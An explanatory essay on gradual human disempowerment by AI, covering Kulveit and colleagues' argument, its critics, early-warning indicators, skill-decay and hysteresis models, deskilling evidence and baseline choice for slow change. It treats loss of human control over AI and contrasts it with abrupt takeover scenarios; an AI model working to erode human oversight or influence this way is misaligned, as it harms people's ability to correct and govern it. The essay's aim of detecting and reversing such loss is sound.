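# Early Warning of Gradual Human Disempowerment: Leading Signals, Trigger Levels and Their Track Record

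## What gradual loss of human influence means, and what a warning has to do

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems replace human participation in them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* and contrasted it with the scenario that most AI safety writing had focused on, in which a powerful system seizes control abruptly. A version of the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

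Unlike an abrupt takeover, a gradual loss of human influence might never produce a distinct event that people can respond to. Anyone who hopes to stop it needs another way to detect it while it can still be reversed. Flood forecasters, central banks and famine relief agencies face similar problems, and they usually rely on early-warning systems. They monitor a quantity that changes before the disaster happens, and they decide in advance the level at which somebody has to act.

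"Influence" is vague, so it helps to start with a definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It describes control as coming in degrees and at different levels, and people can lose it at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. Delegation means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person used to handle. A shop owner who delegates the invoicing to software, for example, still runs the shop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly holds that delegation is not disempowerment while people can still replace or revise the arrangement, and that the loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. Researchers have begun to model this last condition formally.

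### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Employers need workers, so they pay wages, which create demand for things people want. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. Culture spreads through human minds, which limits how far it can drift from what people find worth repeating.

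If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, the dependence on human workers disappears. People's deliberate control weakens too, because a consumer without a wage has little to spend and a government that draws its revenue from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. In the extreme, Kulveit and colleagues envisage people who can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and who might in the worst case be unable to meet their own basic needs.

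David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave a historical argument for the political half of the case in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He argued that liberal democracy spread at about the time of the Industrial Revolution because nations that educated and enfranchised their citizens built better armies and richer economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. This history is contestable, since plenty of industrial states with mass armies were dictatorships, but the argument can rest on the weaker claim that being needed gives people bargaining power.

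Wiblin objected that humans would own the AI systems and collect the profits. Duvenaud replied with the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. The economic argument is probably weakest here, because Duvenaud admits he has no decisive explanation of why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever. He says only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

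### Why people might fail to notice, or to correct it

Each step benefits whoever takes it. Firms that replace staff with cheaper systems gain ground on rivals that don't. Duvenaud expects politicians who rely on AI advisers to do their jobs better, and voters to feel better represented, at least in the short run. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) argue that the process is dangerous because no single change appears catastrophic.

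Prosperity can also hide the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks. Growth figures would look good throughout. Duvenaud thinks this stage could last a long time, and that the frightening part would come only when the machine economy has grown enough to compete with people for land or energy.

The pressures also reinforce one another. Money buys political influence, political influence shapes the rules under which people make money, and both affect what a culture treats as normal. One *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a current example. Its author used to cite lobbying by AI systems as the standard example of a runaway effect, but then noticed that people with an economic interest in AI were already turning that interest into political influence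 by ordinary human means.

The remedies also weaken as the process goes on. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Rulers who order troops to fire on a crowd depend on the troops' obedience, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated security forces would remove that check. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments rush to relieve sectors in visible collapse while neglecting the slow erosion of people's economic role. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) similarly worry in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that subtle losses of control in armed forces might go undetected until commanders have already ceded authority.

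### What Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure

"Gradual Disempowerment" lists candidate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The economic indicators are labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that still run on people. Cultural indicators could track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become, and how the way culture is passed on changes. The political indicators are the complexity of legislation, as a stand-in for whether a human can still understand it; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services; and how much democratic procedures still change outcomes.

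These indicators differ considerably in how directly they measure human influence. Statistical offices already publish labour's share of income, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The share of content that AI produces measures AI activity, and a society could let machines write most of its prose without losing control of anything important. Whether democratic procedures still change outcomes is a much more direct indicator of influence, but it is also much harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

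The paper also leaves open where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised, a question that matters more for a warning system. It therefore offers things to watch but no level at which to worry. Fifteen months later, Moon and Boudreaux still found no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human influence, though they propose some of their own. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, now gathers indicators of this sort.

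### The objection that societies push back

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences published the most developed critique so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, because they treat society as passive. But people interpret new technology, argue about it and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Institutions also differ, so Europe, China and the United States are unlikely to follow the same path at the same speed. People who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back. Jedlička expects branching paths and open conflict, and thinks anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a social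 rupture before the technology arrives.

Defenders had already answered parts of this. Kulveit's essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) describes a pattern in conversations about the paper. When told that people may lose economic power, listeners reply that the state will redistribute; when told that the state may stop listening, they appeal to democratic culture; when told that culture may drift, they go back to economics or government. Each reply is reasonable alone, but Kulveit argues that falling reliance on humans weakens all of these systems at once, so none can be counted on to make up for the loss of the others. Duvenaud does expect protest, but he thinks it would backfire. If 30% or 40% of people had their days free to block roads, he argues, governments could not keep tolerating civil disobedience as they do today, and they would no longer need to let people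 move about freely to get to work.

Jedlička also concedes several points that support the defence. A failed revolt may entrench the existing order for decades. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but inferring that they always will is survivorship bias. And events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that human influence will decline smoothly and uniformly worldwide. It weakens the underlying mechanism less, because most of the resistance it describes depends on the same leverage that people are expected to lose. The screenwriters, for example, could strike because studios needed scripts. The two sides disagree largely about whether the backlash will come while people still have something to withhold. If that is right, a credible early warning would be more useful in society as Jedlička sees it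 than as Kulveit does, because people would be ready to act on it.

### The vocabulary of warning

A *leading indicator* changes before the outcome of concern, as a barometer falls before a storm. A *lagging indicator*, such as insurance claims for storm damage, changes only once the outcome has arrived, so it can be accurate but comes too late to serve as a warning.

A *threshold* is the point in a system beyond which change becomes abrupt or hard to undo. For a river, it is the top of the bank. A *trigger level* is a value that people choose, such as a mark painted half a metre below the top of the bank. When the water reaches the mark, the flood warden must start knocking on doors. People can move the mark without changing the height of the bank. *Lead time* is the time between the warning and the moment when action would come too late. If the warden knocks at noon and the only road out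 floods at five, the lead time is five hours.

A *hit* is a warning followed by the event it warned of, such as a smoke alarm that sounds when the kitchen is on fire. A *false alarm* is a warning without the event, as when burnt toast sets off the smoke alarm. The *base rate* is how often the event happens in general, regardless of any warning. The same forecast of snow in Oslo deserves far more trust in January, when snow is common, than in July, when it is almost unheard of.

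Suppose a flood service has watched a river through 100 springs, 10 of which ended in a flood (the figures are invented).

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 18 false alarms | 26 |
| No warning | 2 misses | 72 quiet springs | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The service caught 8 of 10 floods, a hit rate of 80%. It also warned in 18 of the 90 springs without a flood, a false alarm rate of 20%. Only 8 of its 26 warnings (31%) came true, because the base rate was low, with floods in just 10 of 100 springs. With the same hit rate and false alarm rate, 80% of warnings would come true on a river that floods every second spring, but only about 4% on one that floods once in a hundred springs.

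Lowering the painted mark catches more floods but produces more false alarms, so where to put it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. To judge an indicator apart from any particular mark, researchers use the *AUC*, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible trigger level. If a teacher uses homework grades to guess who will fail an exam, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pupil who failed had worse homework grades than a randomly chosen pupil who passed, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5, a perfect indicator scores 1, and the flood service's yes-or-no warning scores 0.8. The AUC doesn't take account of the base rate, so when the event is rare, an indicator can have an excellent AUC even though most of its warnings are false alarms.

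Nobody can fill in the table for gradual disempowerment. No society has yet gone through the whole process, so the column of bad outcomes is empty, the base rate is unknown, and no indicator has an AUC for the event itself. Evidence about methods has to come from fields where disasters have already happened. Also, as Jedlička remarks, a prophecy can defeat itself. If people heed a warning and avert the loss, anyone naively counting false alarms will include that successful warning.

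### What makes a warning useful

A warning has to come early enough for people to respond, and how early that is depends on how long the response takes. People can evacuate a village in an afternoon, but rebuilding a profession that has stopped training recruits takes years. An indicator that gave six months' notice of the profession's decline would technically be a leading indicator but would be of no practical help. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators as one way that those trying to stay in control can fail to sense what is happening around them.

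A warning also has to be specific. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), who study warnings of abrupt climate change, argue in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that nobody can quantify the skill of a prediction that has no timescale. "Human influence is declining" can never quite turn out false. A more useful warning would be "Within five years this tax office will be unable to assess a return without the AI system", because it can be tested and it identifies what the tax office needs to fix. Du Plessis and colleagues add that if a measure costs nothing and would help should the event occur, people should take it without waiting for a signal. Warnings matter where acting is expensive, and there each false alarm makes the warning system less credible.

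Finally, someone must be able to act on the warning. Du Plessis and colleagues stress that an accurate signal achieves little without a decision-maker who has options, and they cite work urging that monitors track political will, money and institutional readiness alongside the system at risk. A rising river usually leaves flood wardens as competent as before, but gradual disempowerment weakens the responders along with everything else. A ministry that has handed its analysis to AI systems may get the warning in good time and lack the staff to judge it. Even organisations able to respond have a reason to let others go first, because every firm and agency that delegates to AI is gaining from it when the warning arrives. A named body therefore has to have a duty to respond, on terms settled before the indicator moves.

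## Judging whether a handover to AI can be reversed

A warning has to come by a deadline only if the loss becomes hard to undo at some point. If people could take any task back from AI systems at any time, they could wait for the damage and then repair it. One common reason waiting fails is *hysteresis*, which means that undoing a change requires going back past the point where it happened. For instance, a fish stock that collapses when boats take 100 tonnes a year might not recover until they take less than 40 (the figures are invented).

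### How hysteresis works

Textbooks illustrate hysteresis with one equation:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of a system, r is the outside pressure on it, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. Suppose the system is a tax office where staff assess tax returns when x is near −1 and AI assesses them when x is near 1. The pressure to automate, r, rises as AI gets cheaper. The office's state stays constant when dx/dt is zero, which happens at x = −1, 0 and 1 if r is 0. The two outer states are stable, so the office goes back to them after a small disturbance, but any small move away from the middle state keeps growing.

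As r rises slowly from 0 to 0.3, the staff-run state moves only from −1 to −0.79, and a visitor would notice little change. At r = 0.385 it reaches −0.58, where it meets the unstable middle state and both disappear. The office then slides to the only stable state left, the AI-run state at 1.15. Cutting the pressure back to 0.38, or even to 0, doesn't bring the staff back, because the AI-run state is still stable there. That state disappears only when r falls to −0.385, where automation has become a burden. Between r = −0.385 and r = 0.385, whether staff or AI runs the office depends on its history.

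In the equation, the handover can always be reversed if r is pushed low enough. A government that can push r no lower than −0.2 will never restore the old office, so reversibility in practice depends on how far someone can push r as well as on the system itself. Prevention takes much less effort than reversal here, since holding r at 0.38 would have kept the staff in place. Systems near such a threshold often recover more slowly from small disturbances, which may offer some warning. However, real tax offices don't follow a cubic equation, and many handovers involve no sudden jump.

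### What stands in the way of a return

Lost skill is the most familiar obstacle. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates deskilling, the erosion of a skill someone already has, from "never-skilling", where AI does the work a beginner would have learned from. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, treats deskilling as the easiest of these harms to fix in principle, because people can resume the practice they gave up. That remedy works for a doctor who used to read scans, but not for a hospital whose doctors all learned with AI and have nobody to teach them to work without it.

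Institutions and fallbacks can also disappear while individuals keep their skills. A welfare agency might close its local offices, end its training scheme, stop keeping records that a person can read, and abolish the post of the official who heard appeals. Even if a thousand competent former caseworkers were still working in other jobs, rebuilding the agency would take money, legislation and time.

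Finally, people who gain from the handover may block its reversal. A supplier wants its contract renewed, and a minister may prefer an AI system to staff who can leak or strike. The handover might then be technically easy to reverse, but nobody with the power to reverse it wants to.

Someone judging a particular handover has to look for all three, because testing whether staff can still do the job doesn't identify who would veto giving it back to them.

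### A model with two stable outcomes

Researchers have modelled skill most closely. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, described a person who faces a stream of similar tasks, does some alone and hands the rest to AI. Write s for the person's skill, a for the AI's skill and p for the share of tasks delegated, all between 0 and 1. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

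ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − p)(1 − s) − c·p·s]

dp/dt = k·p(1 − p)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning, which increases with the share of tasks people keep and with how much they have left to learn. The term c·p·s represents forgetting, which increases with the share they delegate and with how much skill they have to lose; c is the strength of decay. In the second equation, delegation rises when the person's expected error, (1 − s)², is larger than the AI's, (1 − a)², and k controls how fast. The factors in front of the brackets keep s and p between 0 and 1.

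If the share of work a person delegates stays fixed, only the first equation matters, and skill always settles at the same level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + c·p). With decay strength c = 2, skill settles at 0.82 for a person who delegates a tenth of the work and at 0.33 for one who delegates half. Anyone who cuts the share back regains skill, so there is no hysteresis.

Delegating to AI erodes people's skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison. If people adjust how much they delegate in response, they delegate more and lose more skill. Huang and Vishnoi proved that this loop has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Each outcome has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting conditions that lead to it. A curve separates the two basins, so two people who start close together but on opposite sides of it end up at opposite extremes.

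The curve is easy to calculate at the point where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI. There, the person has no reason to delegate more or less, so the outcome depends on whether they learn faster than they forget. With decay strength 2, learning and forgetting balance when (1 − p)(1 − a) = 2·p·a, which gives p = (1 − a)/(1 + a). Above that share, the person's skill starts to fall below the AI's, and they gradually become dependent on it. The table gives this critical share, and what it would be if skills decayed more slowly.

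| Skill of both person and AI | Critical share, decay strength 2 | Decay strength 1 | Decay strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The critical share falls as skill rises because an expert has less left to learn and more to forget. There is reason to doubt the 5% figure. In these equations, practice raises skill only by correcting errors, so a near-expert who does nine tasks in ten unaided still declines, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. The figure also depends heavily on the decay strength, and the value of 2 used here is an illustrative default that has not been measured.

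The shape of the boundary is more informative than its exact position. It slopes upward, so people with less skill can safely delegate less, and beginners are the most exposed. Hysteresis appears here too, because someone who has already lost most of a skill must cut delegation much further to recover it than they would have needed to in order to keep it. The boundary also moves down as AI improves, so a person who changes nothing can end up above it after an upgrade.

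Huang and Vishnoi also showed that AI help can raise a person's performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than if they had worked alone. This result assumes that practice alone eventually makes a person perfect, and so better than the AI. If the AI is better than any human will ever be, performance need not fall. People would still lose the ability to manage without the AI, which is the loss that matters for human influence, and this loss would not show up in any measure of output.

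### A proposed collapse point, and how well it holds up

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, applied a similar idea to whole populations and put a number on the danger point. In the same letters as before, their equations are:

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − β·s·p

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[γ(a − s) + δ·p̄]

Learning now builds on existing skill, so a person with none learns very slowly. The small number ε, set at 0.01, represents the ability to relearn from scratch. α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting, and γ is how strongly people respond to the AI's advantage. The last term is peer pressure, where p̄ is the average delegation in the population and δ is the strength of the pressure, so people may delegate to an AI that is slightly worse than they are because everyone else does.

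Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with 50 runs for each level of AI capability. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 as long as AI capability was below 0.80. It was 0.59 when AI capability reached 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and under 0.05 at 0.95. They then required the simulated people to do some tasks without AI. With AI capability at 0.90, 20% mandatory practice raised human capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues highlight this as preserving 92% more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full capability. Raising human capability above 0.50 took 40% practice.

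The collapse near 0.85 depends partly on how the simulation is set up. Without randomness, the equations keep the skilled state stable until AI capability reaches 1. In the simulations, chance fluctuations push people out of that state at lower levels of AI capability. Because the system has two stable outcomes, the result also depends on where people start, and the simulated people all start with a capability of about 0.80 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. When Park and colleagues varied the other settings one at a time, the collapse point ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

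The paper's claim of irreversibility is weaker still. According to the paper, a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The supplement puts recovery from zero to half capability at about 2,000 time steps, while the main text gives recovery times of at most 78. Solving the equation with the stated values gives about 92. Losing the skill takes about as long. Under full delegation and at the baseline rate of forgetting, capability falls from 0.80 to 0.05 in roughly 92 steps. So the simulated people fail to recover mainly because they keep delegating, and if an authority made them stop, their skill would return about as fast as it was lost. If this is right, the third obstacle, whether anyone has the power and the will to order a return, matters more than how fast skill is lost and regained.

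Park and colleagues fitted the model to four fields: school mathematics, endoscopy, GPS navigation and airline flying. In each, they used a single decline, measured after one period of exposure, to estimate one unknown, the rate of forgetting. A curve with one adjustable parameter can always pass through one point, as they acknowledge, so these fits can't show that the model is right. With three parameters, the model also closely reproduced 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, the international school tests. But that fit depends on internet adoption between 2003 and 2022, before AI chatbots were in ordinary use. Many other things changed in schools over those two decades, and the researchers concede that the analysis can't establish cause.

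A table in the paper estimates AI capability by dividing AI scores on four professional benchmarks by expert human scores. By that measure, GPT-4 had already passed the 0.85 threshold in March 2023, at 0.86, and later models reached 0.94 to 0.96. Benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real jobs, the threshold may be wrong, or a slow collapse may have begun. Nobody can rule out a slow collapse, because the model's time steps have no fixed length in years. In any of these cases, an alarm set at 0.85 would have been on since 2023. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model, and say that existing evidence supports their decay rates but not the two stable outcomes.

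### What happened when people lost AI help

To test for two stable outcomes, researchers would have to take AI away from people who have relied on it for different lengths of time, then track who recovers. Most experiments end after the first test people take without AI.

The largest recent experiments come from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 354 American adults online and gave a random group of them GPT-5 in a sidebar for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. On those last three, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. A second experiment with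 667 people fixed this flaw by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison wasn't randomised. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts even a day. People are unlikely to lose a skill in that time, so the results probably reflect missed practice and lower motivation.

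Other studies of learning have mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, though the two groups may have differed to begin with. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised students' test scores by 7.2 percentage points, though some of the gain later faded. In an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised with GPT-4 did worse in later exams, but a tutor version built to give hints reduced the harm. The tutor result looks more like prevention than recovery, since those students hadn't lost the skill first, although Park and colleagues read it as a sign of recovery.

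Italy created an accidental experiment when it blocked ChatGPT in April 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, and that less experienced programmers improved. This is mildly reassuring about dependence on the chatbots of early 2023, but people had used those for only a few months, and programmers now delegate far more.

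The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without it in the three months after.

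Nobody randomised the order of the two periods, so other changes could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that heavier workloads may make doctors miss more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall, which is odd if skill declined. Replying to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as a way of generating hypotheses.

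The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing recovery. Between 2021 and 2025, 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may wear off once the AI is gone.

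That is the most encouraging result so far, but it is limited. The AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. Several of the less experienced doctors performed only a couple of dozen examinations or fewer in the last phase. The margin of error for the experienced group is also wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

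On this evidence, AI help can weaken unaided performance in the short run, especially when it supplies answers, but nobody has shown that the loss is permanent. Researchers have not tested a profession after a decade of heavy delegation or followed a generation that learned its trade entirely with AI, and a loss would be hardest to reverse in those cases.

### Taking institutions back

The longest record of people regaining lost influence comes from countries that slid away from democracy. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues examined such episodes from 1900 to 2023 in *When autocratization is reversed* (2025). Decline soon gave way to renewed democratisation in 52% of them, and in 73% of those from the last 30 years. About nine in ten of these turnarounds restored democracy to its earlier level or better. But Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr found in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that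 most recoveries since the mid-1990s were short-lived, with decline often resuming within about five years.

Even the optimistic figures probably overstate the chances of reversing gradual disempowerment. Voters, judges, strikers and disobedient soldiers brought about many of the turnarounds. They could do so because rulers needed their cooperation, a need that Kulveit and colleagues expect to shrink.

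Governments have also returned automated services to human staff. Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM in 2006 to automate and centralise decisions on welfare eligibility. As Virginia Eubanks describes in *Automating Inequality* (2018), call centres and document processing replaced the local caseworkers who had followed each family's case, and many people lost benefits over trivial paperwork errors. The state cancelled the contract in 2009 and brought back face-to-face contact with caseworkers, but kept parts of the new system. The lawsuits between Indiana and IBM lasted about a decade.

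Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to send welfare debt notices with little human checking. After a legal challenge, the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, so officials again had to find evidence before claiming that somebody owed money. In 2020, the government promised to refund about A$721 million.

Both systems were much simpler than today's AI, and both were in place for only a few years, so experienced staff were still available. More importantly, both failed visibly, and victims complained, journalists investigated and courts got involved. An AI system that makes better decisions than the caseworkers did would create no such pressure to remove it, even as the office lost its ability to work without it.

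An agency can check how far this has gone by switching the AI off for a day. In a letter responding to the Polish study and sharing its title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended that hospitals regularly practise working without AI and separately audit how staff perform with and without it. Such a drill would expose missing skills and fallbacks fairly quickly. It is a poorer test of whether powerful interests would block a permanent return, although a refusal to permit the drill would be some evidence that they would.

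## Choosing the reference point for slow change

Suppose an agency switches off its AI for a day and finds that staff can handle 60% of the usual cases. It learns little from this unless it knows how many they could handle before. It needs a *baseline*, a reference value or period for measuring change. When change is slow, the choice of baseline can determine whether anyone notices a problem.

### How people lose track

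The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the difficulty in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured later losses from there. The stocks were smaller by the time the next generation started work, and that generation took the smaller stocks as normal. Each generation could therefore report a modest decline while a species nearly disappeared. To show what the scientists were overlooking, Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets.

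In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished two ways this can happen. In *generational amnesia*, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In *personal amnesia*, people who lived through the change have forgotten it. An office could correct generational amnesia, but not personal amnesia, by asking its older staff how they used to work.

The evidence for generational amnesia is mixed. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020) surveyed the public online about ten British bird species and found that perceptions of past abundance shifted with each generation. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that older participants judged the declines of the house sparrow and the tree pipit more accurately and were more likely to support conserving them. Only a few participants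 showed personal amnesia. However, *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a study of environmental managers, found that experience had no significant effect on how many birds they thought there were or should be. Any effect a larger sample might detect would be too small to matter much in practice. Managers may do better than the public because they work with written records, though the study didn't establish that.

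Perceptions can also shift well within a lifetime. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion tweets from the continental United States to measure how long people keep mentioning unusual weather. They counted tweets about the weather for each county and week between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared each week's temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that time of year, and checked how often the county had seen similar departures from that average in the previous 15 years. Because some counties had warmed and others had cooled, people facing temperatures equally far from the 1981–1990 average differed in how often they had recently experienced them.

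Unusual cold in an already cold season prompted more tweets about the weather, but after about five years of such cold the extra tweets had disappeared. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. To check whether people had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Mood was still worse after five to ten years of exposure, so the temperatures still bothered people even though they had stopped remarking on them.

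The researchers applied this short memory to 40 high-emissions simulations of the 21st century. Temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average, yet in about a quarter of years they were lower than people with such a memory would expect. Tweets are a rough measure of what people notice, and Moore and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to get used to floods and storms than to changes in average temperature. A slow handover of decisions to AI is probably more like a gradual change in temperature than like a flood.

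### Making slow change visible

The way data is presented also affects how people judge slow change. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Grace Liu, Jake Snell and colleagues (2025) told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers gave both datasets equally strong trends. Both groups rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

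SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports that the yes-or-no graph produced higher ratings than the temperature graph, 7.5 against 6.6. With real records from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the experiments, with 799 people in total, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a small to medium effect. People who saw only the lake record even perceived a larger temperature rise than people who saw the temperatures.

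Grace Liu and colleagues suspected that the yes-or-no data created an illusion of a sudden shift. In a follow-up, 73% of those who saw the lake record perceived a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, and the lake group agreed more closely on the year. This supports their explanation, but losing a skating lake is also sadder than a slightly warmer winter, and the researchers acknowledge in Springer Nature Communities' *Informing the Boiling Frog* that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also play a part.

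A welfare agency could borrow the method by publishing whether its staff passed a no-AI drill each year. A run of passes followed by a run of fails would get attention, but it might also lead people to look for a single event behind the change when there wasn't one. Pass/fail results also wouldn't show any decline before the first fail. The agency should therefore publish the underlying scores as well.

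### Four baselines for the same decline

Suppose people have long made 80% of an agency's decisions, and their share then falls by one point a year. The agency must respond once the share is 10 points below its baseline. The table compares three baselines under that rule with a fixed minimum, under which the agency must respond whenever the share is below 60%. The figures are invented.

| Baseline | Points below it, year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Response due |
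|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, 80% | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | Year 10 |
| Average of the previous ten years | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Never |
| Estimate without AI, falling 0.3 points a year | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 | Year 15 |
| Minimum, 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Year 21 |

The rolling average fails because it falls along with the share. In year 40 people make 40% of decisions, but the average for the previous ten years is only 45.5%, so the gap is 5.5 points, the same as in year 10. If the decline then stopped, the gap would close over the next decade and the indicator would return to normal, even though people would be making half the share of decisions they once did.

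When a share falls by *d* points a year and is compared with its average over the previous *n* years, the gap between the two settles at *d*(*n* + 1)/2. With a ten-year average, a 10-point trigger therefore responds only to declines faster than about 1.8 points a year. A 19-year average would let it respond to a decline of one point a year, but not until year 19. Public opinion may be an even worse alarm. Moore's Twitter users judged the weather against what they remembered from two to eight years before. If people judged AI's role the same way, they would never perceive a gap of more than about 5 points during that one-point decline.

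A rolling average is the wrong main baseline for a loss that people expect to be gradual. It is better suited to detecting sudden jumps, as when bank regulators compare credit with its own moving trend. It also adjusts to harmless drift, so an old change doesn't keep the alarm on forever.

A fixed past period is easy to understand, and small losses measured against it add up. But the period is hard to choose. A year with a hiring boom or a pandemic makes later years look abnormal, and climate scientists use baselines ranging from preindustrial times to the last 30 years. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated, because after a few decades an agency may do such different work that "80% of decisions in 2020" no longer means much. And the past wasn't necessarily good, since some of the decisions people used to make were tedious and they were glad to give them up.

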